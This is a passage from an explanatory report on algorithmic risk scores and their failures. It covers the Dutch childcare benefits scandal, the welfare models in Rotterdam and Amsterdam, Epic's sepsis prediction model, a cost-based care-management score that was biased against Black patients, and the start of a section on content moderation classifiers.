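Courts have continued to use such tools. In 2017 Michigan issued the *COMPAS at PSI Manual*, on using COMPAS in presentence reports, which describes the aim as assessing risk and recommending programmes that reduce reoffending. More recently, *Algorithmic fairness* reported that judges and parole boards had increasingly relied on risk scores over the past decade, including to decide the length of sentences, a use that the Wisconsin court had prohibited. Lawyers still argue over Dressel and Farid's results. Some commentators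 cite them to show that expert testimony based on such scores adds nothing an ordinary person could not work out, a view that *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* disputes.

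## Welfare fraud scores in the Netherlands

Dutch authorities have used machine learning to choose which people on benefits to check for mistakes and fraud. The tax authority began scoring applications for childcare benefit in 2013, and its treatment of parents brought down the national government in January 2021. Rotterdam scored all its welfare recipients until it paused its model in 2021. Amsterdam tested its own model, Smart Check, for bias, tried it on live applications, and then decided not to adopt it. In all three cases, as with COMPAS, officials made the decisions and used the scores to decide where to look.

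### How the childcare benefits model worked

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use. After the year ends, it works out the correct amount, and parents who received too much have to repay the difference.

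Until 2012 the tax authority's benefits office focused on paying quickly and did most of its checking afterwards, according to PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatie model* (2023), a study the office commissioned. The office then decided to look for mistakes before they grew into debts. A scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarians added political pressure, and the office hurried its "risk classification model" into use.

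The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff trained it on past applications that officials had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. It learned which characteristics were more common among the incorrect applications and weighted them accordingly. For childcare benefit, these included the parent's income, age, benefit debts and number of children, and the distance between home and nursery. Each month the model gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

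The model predicted errors of any kind, so an honest mistake counted the same as fraud. Paying only a small part of the childcare bill was one strong signal of error, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little. The poorest parents tended to pay little, since the state paid most of their costs.

Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The office included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch citizenship. Lacking it raised the score, though not enough to produce a high score by itself. Someone with both Dutch and another citizenship counted as Dutch.

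The ministry found that a disproportionate number of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications came from single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000. It said this was partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

The results of officials' checks also became training examples, so the model could learn to repeat the officials' mistakes. The ministry acknowledged that officials had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. The office added some randomly selected applications to the training data to include cases the model would not have picked, but the same officials judged those applications too.

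### What the office checked, and what officials could see

In 2013 the office tested whether each indicator helped separate correct applications from incorrect ones, and dropped those that did not. The same year, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the use of citizenship. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

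Checking whether the model treated groups differently would have required comparing their scores and error rates. The office instead evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money the model brought in. The Ministerie van Financiën says it did not properly examine the overall results until late 2019, for an advisory committee. The office adopted the model's data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down for good. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that nobody had assessed the risks to human rights before the model went into use.

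Officials were supposed to provide a check on the model, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that they could not see why it had picked an application. They therefore had to search the whole application for something wrong, rather than check the particular fact that had raised the score, such as the distance to the nursery. PwC found that officials did know the applications had high scores, and staff said that some may have searched especially hard to confirm them. Such a review is likely to find more errors than one by someone who does not expect any.

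### From a high score to a full repayment demand

The first effect of a high score was a delay in payment. Amnesty describes this as a suspension of benefits, but according to the ministry, existing recipients kept their old amount while the office held back any increase they had asked for. New applicants waited a month, sometimes several, which could leave a parent unable to pay the nursery.

If the official suspected an error, the office asked the parents for documents, but often gave no answer when they asked what was wrong. The official could then approve the application, change the amount or treat the parent as a fraudster. As Amnesty International explains, a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete personal contribution, was enough for the office to stop the benefit and demand back everything it had already paid.

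Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,500 a year. The state pays 96%, or €12,000, and she owes the nursery the other €500 but has proof of paying only €300. If the office reduced her benefit in proportion, it would pay 96% of €12,300, or €11,808, and she would have to repay €192. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have to repay the full €12,000. Poor parents faced the largest demands because they had received the most.

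The office could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying the debt in instalments. Amnesty reports that the office automatically applied this label to parents marked as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. According to a government letter published by 1848.nl, government auditors confirmed that for twelve days in February 2016 the office labelled everyone with a childcare debt above €3,000 for a single year, without further checks. This was meant to reduce the tax authority's workload. Officials also had a financial reason to be severe, because the office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods.

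Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and parents reported illness and divorce.

### The model's share of the harm

PwC traced what happened to the applications that the model selected between 2014 and 2019. The office used the model for both childcare and rent benefits:

| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected because of a high score | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Investigated | 20,650 | 55,572 |
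| Benefit lowered | 16,336 | 45,255 |
| Benefit raised | 1,814 | 4,115 |
| Parent or tenant later labelled with intent or gross negligence | 2,751 | 599 |

Officials lowered the benefit in about four in five investigations. PwC counts these cases as repayments that the office prevented, since the recipients would otherwise have received too much. That count is probably too high, because some of the cuts were mistakes. But the model also caught real errors, and parents whose benefits the office corrected early avoided a larger debt later.

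About 10.6% of the selected childcare benefit applications ended with the label, compared with 0.9% of those for rent benefit. The same model selected both, so much of the difference probably arose after selection, partly because childcare benefit involved larger sums and was treated more strictly. PwC could not establish whether the labels resulted from the checks the model prompted.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had said they were victims. Even if all 16,336 cuts had been unjustified and each had affected a different parent, they would account for less than two fifths of that number. The comparison is rough because some of those who came forward were not victims and PwC's figures leave out 2013. The office also did not use the model in the calculation after the end of each year, when it made its final demands.

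Officials came to suspect many other families through their investigations of organised fraud. PwC examined documents from 142 of these investigations and found that risk scores had helped to start or steer only a handful, although the records were incomplete. In 2014, after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, officials requested data on every Ghanaian who had applied for childcare benefit, about 6,000 people. Officials also described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest", according to Amnesty.

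The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used odds ratios to compare how these processes affected people of foreign and Dutch descent, as it explained in an article for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. A person's odds of selection are the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected. An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's.

| Process | 2014 | 2018 |
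|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Separate rule for large, high-risk benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigations of organised fraud | 16.10 | Ended that year |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

At the model's 2018 ratio, if half of all applicants had been of foreign descent, about 85 of every 100 people it selected would have been too. The disparity was even greater in the investigations run by officials. These comparisons do not adjust for income or for how often each group made mistakes, so the Institute treated them as grounds for a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the benefits office could try to rebut.

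Citizenship had lost most of its weight in the model by 2018, but the ratio was still 5.74. Income and other characteristics that differ between the groups probably explain much of the remaining gap, so deleting the citizenship indicator in 2013 would have only partly reduced the gap.

The model exposed poor and foreign-born parents to far more checks than other parents, but the extreme consequences came mostly from the strict law and the officials who enforced it. A less biased model under the same rules would still have ruined families, though a smaller share of them would have been migrants. If parents had only had to repay money in proportion to their errors, even the biased model would have done much less damage.

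### Late corrections and slow compensation

The warnings began years before the office stopped using the model:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy ombudsman questions the citizenship indicator |
| April 2017 | The data protection authority receives a tip about the use of dual nationality |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families |
| October 2018 | The benefits office removes citizenship from the childcare model |
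| October 2019 | The highest administrative court rules on the all-or-nothing approach |
| November 2019 | The office stops using the model |
| July 2020 | The office shuts the model down for good, and the data protection authority publishes its findings |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry reports |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |
| November 2021 | The data protection authority fines the finance minister |

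The office removed citizenship as a factor in the model five and a half years after launch, because it no longer helped predict errors. It stopped using the model in 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Concern about discrimination prompted neither change. Only the final shutdown had a legal reason: the model did not comply with European privacy law.

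The court rulings of October 2019 probably mattered more to parents. They restored the principle that a penalty should be in proportion to the mistake. The inquiry report of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, also covers these rulings. It concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the whole cabinet resigned the month after the report was published.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) set fines totalling €2.75 million for the citizenship indicator, officials' searches by nationality and the storage of Dutch citizens' other nationalities. The authority found the indicator discriminatory, and also unnecessary because the office could have checked whether applicants had the right of residence that the benefit requires. The decision came more than four and a half years after the first tip, partly because the authority was short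 of staff, as Computable reported.

Amnesty went further and described the model's use of citizenship as racial profiling. The government replied in August 2021 that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This was a weak defence, since the finance minister had accepted the data protection authority's findings almost a year earlier.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By early 2026 the benefits office had completed nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases and was handling claims for further damages (1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026)). The government wants everyone entitled to these damages to receive an offer by the end of 2027. One foundation was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to handle at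 least 675 a month to meet that target (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)).

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims under the compensation scheme. At €30,000 each, their payments come to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

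The state's liability may still grow. In a judgment published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, as van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti noted in their questions to the government, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

The benefits office started again without the old training examples rather than repair the old model. In September 2021 it began a trial of fixed rules on 500 applications for rent benefit. One rule flagged applications in which the rent had changed three times in quick succession. Officials could see which rule an application had triggered and told the applicant. Checks on the tax authority's wider set of selection tools took much longer. In December 2025 the tax authority submitted a plan for testing them, which the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) assessed in *Beoordeling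 Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and city officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. Some of those investigated only had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom.

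The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed outside auditors warned about it. They had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results, WIRED reported in an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Because people did not know their scores, complaints would have been a poor way to discover the model's mistakes.

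The details became public in March 2023, when Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published a reconstruction. They had obtained the model and its training data through freedom of information requests, although Rotterdam officials had sent some of the key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). With both, the journalists could rebuild the system and test how it scored different people, which nobody outside the tax authority had been able to do with the childcare model.

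The reconstruction showed that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Limited Dutch raised a person's score, and so did appearing shy to a social worker, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Limited Dutch is much more common among migrants, so a model that uses it can disadvantage them without using their nationality. Scoring shyness also turns one official's opinion into a number that the next official may take for objective evidence.

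The journalists also concluded that the model was inaccurate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed it for the investigation, called it essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). If that is right, the city could have drawn names at random and found about as many errors, while spreading home visits evenly across all groups. Random checks would also have given the city a fair sample for testing any later model.

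### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021, Amsterdam set out to show that a city could use AI to detect welfare fraud fairly and effectively. Its model, Smart Check, scored new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's scored people already receiving it. According to the city's entry in the national register of algorithms, Smart Check used 15 pieces of information and learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to need further investigation. An official then examined the applications it flagged.

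Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so officials can see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. The benefits office's staff could not do this. The city also consulted outsiders and left sensitive characteristics such as nationality out of the model.

Tests on past data showed bias, initially against migrants and men, according to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by Mark, a technology speaker. Amsterdam responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

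An invented example shows how a common form of reweighting works. Suppose officials marked 150 of 300 past applications from migrants (50%) for investigation, and 210 of 700 from other people (30%). The overall rate is 36%. To give both groups that rate, the developers count each marked application from a migrant as 0.72 of a case and each unmarked one as 1.28. For other people, they count each marked application as 1.2 and each unmarked one as about 0.91. In the weighted data, being a migrant no longer predicts being marked for investigation.

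This correction makes sense if officials' prejudice caused the original difference. If migrants' applications did need more investigation, perhaps because the forms were hard to understand, the new weights would make the model flag too many applications from everyone else. Balancing the data by nationality also does not balance it by gender. As with COMPAS, improving one measure of fairness can worsen another.

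The city checked the revised model for bias across characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and was satisfied enough to begin a pilot on real applications. The pilot again showed bias, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The city also found the model was not effective enough, according to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city then scrapped the system (Rainforest Journalism Fund).

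The new bias may have come from the reweighting, from differences between past and new applicants, or partly from chance, since a pilot covers far fewer people than years of past records. Tests on stored data had not predicted it. This supports the argument that developers can learn some things only through real use, but Amsterdam learned them in a limited trial before deciding whether to adopt the model. Applicants whom the model wrongly flagged in the pilot still faced an unnecessary investigation, though far fewer people were at risk than if the city had scored every application for six years.

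Amsterdam spent a great deal of time and money on precautions and ended up without a usable model. But the pilot served the purpose the city had set beforehand, which was to decide whether the new method was better for its residents. When the city found that it was not, it had no backlog of wrongly accused people to compensate.

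## Hospital risk scores: Epic's sepsis model and a care-management score

Hundreds of US hospitals began using Epic Systems' score for predicting sepsis before anyone had published a large independent test of it. Epic also supplies the patient-record software that many of those hospitals use. When University of Michigan researchers tested the score in 2021, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A second widely used score, which picked patients for extra care, ranked Black patients too low because it predicted how much their care would cost rather than how ill they were. In both cases, much of the trouble came from what the developers had trained the model to predict.

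### What an early warning is worth

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, resemble those of many other illnesses, so doctors often cannot recognize sepsis until it is well advanced.

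Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. If the delay itself causes the extra deaths, then among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die anyway, treating everyone an hour later would cause about four more deaths.

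A sepsis warning is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, and it adds little once the patient is already on antibiotics. Staff also have to check each false alarm, and those who see too many begin to ignore the warnings.

### The first version

Epic trained its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and keeps the weights small so that chance patterns in the training data affect the score less. The facts include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The weights were the same in every hospital and did not change. Every 15 or 20 minutes the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a score above the threshold the hospital has chosen triggers an alert.

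Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although University of Colorado Health had licensed it the year before. Hospitals that already used Epic's records software could add the model easily, and hundreds did. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

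In an early test in Colorado, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the hospitals' existing warning score on 8,206 stays. Epic's model did better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues thought this was partly because the model did not run in emergency departments or on every ward. One author worked at Epic, so at least one person at the company knew of the late alerts by February 2019.

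### The Michigan test

In June 2021 a Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the first large outside test. It covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
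| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Reassessing patients at every alert to find those who would develop sepsis in the next four hours would have taken 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

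Doctors working without the alerts did better than the model. They gave antibiotics in time, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, to about 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. These are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, and they accounted for one in 38 flagged stays.

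In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply. The company counted the 183 patients as a benefit because the model would probably have identified people "who otherwise might have been missed". It also objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms.

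The point about the 183 patients is fair, though Epic did not weigh them against the other 6,788 flagged stays. The point about the threshold is weaker. Michigan used 6 for its own alerts on the wards, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC would have been 0.63 at any threshold.

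A study in August 2023 found that the model predicted sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the alerts were late because the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most hospitals did, the opposite of its objection two years earlier. Epic was describing a real trade-off both times, but its model gave hospitals a poor choice between many false alarms and late warnings.

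### Why Epic's own figures looked better

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said his team and Epic had defined sepsis and its starting time differently. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis.

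The model's inputs added to this problem because they included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 10:15 the score jumps, partly because of the antibiotics, and at 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard test would count this as a correct warning 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor had acted before the alert appeared.

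Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
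| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked excellent when the test included scores from after sepsis had begun, but it ranked patients no better than chance when the test used only scores from before doctors had acted. All three rows use the same definition of sepsis, so in Michigan the timing of the scores alone could produce a gap as large as the one between Epic's figures and the outside test.

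Some of the fall occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which supports the idea that it was relying on doctors' suspicions, but the simple model's result suggests that predicting sepsis this early was also very difficult with the data available.

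Tests elsewhere gave widely different results. *Alert to Action* reports that Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, checked the model on its own patients for six months and found an AUC no worse than Epic's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common, though those hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning.

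TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that pooled the outside studies published up to August 2025. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is true, but it also means hospitals had used those models for years.

### The second version

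Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Dutta and colleagues date its release to November 2022, more than four years after the first version.

The new model differs in three main ways. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of organ damage as well as a suspected infection, instead of relying on bills. Each health system can also train it on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, for example, used about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.

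Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Because the systems need different thresholds, the researchers compared them at the score that caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
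| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version kept running in the background on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version was better at every site and every threshold, and this time the results agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version was still better when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, and its AUCs were then 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors.

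False alarms remain common. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Scores also differ so much between hospitals that a hospital using Emory's threshold of 37 could miss most of its sepsis cases.

The AUCs also exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and this excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. In Michigan, where the excluded share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no alert, but the study did not test this.

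The evaluation may also be circular. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which then make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the model changed, so the effect was probably small. But the first version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so both periods could contain some of the same error.

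Hospitals have been slow to switch. By August 2025, nearly three years after the release, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic could not replace the model everywhere at once, because each health system had to decide to switch, train the new model and choose a threshold.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

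The AUC for the second version depends heavily on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

An invented example with two patients shows how this can happen. The first develops sepsis, and the model gives these scores beforehand:

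| Hours before sepsis began | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The second patient gets scores of 20 and 15 and goes home without sepsis.

For the per-patient test, Tuttle and colleagues used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Here the sepsis patient scores 40 and the other patient scores 20, so the model ranks them correctly and the AUC is 1.

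The per-prediction test counts each score separately and checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Sepsis followed the scores of 10 and 40, but not the other five. Pairing each of those two scores with each of the other five gives ten pairs. The 40 is higher than all five, but the 10 is higher than only the 9 and the 8. The model ranks seven of the ten pairs correctly, so the AUC falls to 0.7. The per-patient test did not count the false alarm at ten hours or the low score at six.

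In the Boston data, there were about six false alarms for every correct one when the researchers counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. For example, eight hours of silence after an alarm at a score of 30 would hide the much more useful alarm at 40. When Tuttle and colleagues modelled this rule, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

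The per-prediction test can also be too harsh, because it counts a warning ten hours ahead as false even though a doctor might welcome it. Other studies found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues got per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight hours. Both tested locally trained versions, whereas the Boston hospitals used the general one. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they never compared a patient in the risky first hours with one on a lower-risk third day.

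The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, it was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but in two thirds of these the emergency department sent the patient home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from very ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

The same caution applies to Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system built for its own hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 and varied little between sites. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work well outside the hospitals it was trained on, which Epic's first version often did not. But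 all the patients were in emergency departments, where Epic's second version also does best, and several of the researchers came from Duke. The fairest comparison would be to run both models on the same patients.

### Whether patients did better

Even a mediocre score can help patients if staff respond well to it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the best evidence on outcomes, a randomised trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Between August and December 2019, the trial assigned emergency patients to normal care or to normal care plus the alert, which went to doctors and a pharmacist.

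Among the 598 patients in the analysis, those in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Their use of antibiotics and fluids was no higher, which counts against the fear that alerts would cause overtreatment. Hospital Healthcare Europe reported no significant difference in deaths in hospital. The trial took place in one emergency department and cannot separate the effect of the score from that of bringing in a pharmacist.

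Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, reported a larger effect at a hospital in South Carolina. Among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% before the hospital switched on the alerts to 15.9% after. Epic has cited this work in its defence. But anything else that changed at the hospital during those 18 months could have contributed, and Cull and colleagues called their study "hypothesis generating". Another hospital study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

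None of these studies found that the first version directly harmed patients. More likely, it took up staff time with false alarms and may have kept hospitals from getting better warnings. The second version predicts better, but hospitals do not know whether it saves more lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes. They called for research on mortality.

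### The score that predicted cost

The care-management score had a simpler flaw. American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many systems use a commercial score to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. By industry estimates, such scores covered about 200 million Americans a year.

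The score used past insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Cost is a tempting target because it appears in every insurer's records and ill people usually cost more to treat. The score did not use race. It also predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a developer who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

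The researchers could find the problem because they had medical records as well as scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Patients with scores in the top 3% were selected automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

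This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Part of the gap arose because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A model that accurately predicts spending will therefore underestimate the needs of patients who cannot get care.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the score selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

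The researchers then tested whether a different target would help by training new models on the same data and changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The manufacturer, which The Washington Post identified as Optum, repeated the main analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new target that combined cost with measures of health, and, unlike with COMPAS, this one change removed most of the disparity. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

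This change was measured on stored data, and much less is known about what happened in hospitals. There appears to be no public count of how many of the manufacturer's customers adopted the new target, or of how many more Black patients entered care-management programmes as a result, so the time to correction is unknown.

A later survey suggests that many hospitals would not notice a similar flaw in another score. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked for bias.

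## Automated content moderation at Google, Facebook and YouTube

Platforms use machine learning classifiers to delete posts, to show them to fewer people and to choose which ones human reviewers should check. These classifiers learn from human raters' judgments of which posts are harmful, and raters can misread a joke, a dialect or a quotation. The care-management score had a similar weakness, because it was trained to predict what patients would cost instead of how ill they were.

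### Labels and thresholds

To build a moderation classifier, a company collects posts and has people label each one, for example as hateful or harmless. The model learns which words and patterns go with each label and gives every new post a score, usually between 0 and 1. The company then chooses a threshold, and the software acts on posts that score above it.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are hateful. An invented classifier might give these results:

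| Threshold | Hateful comments removed | Hateful comments missed | Harmless comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 700 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 100 | 6,000 |

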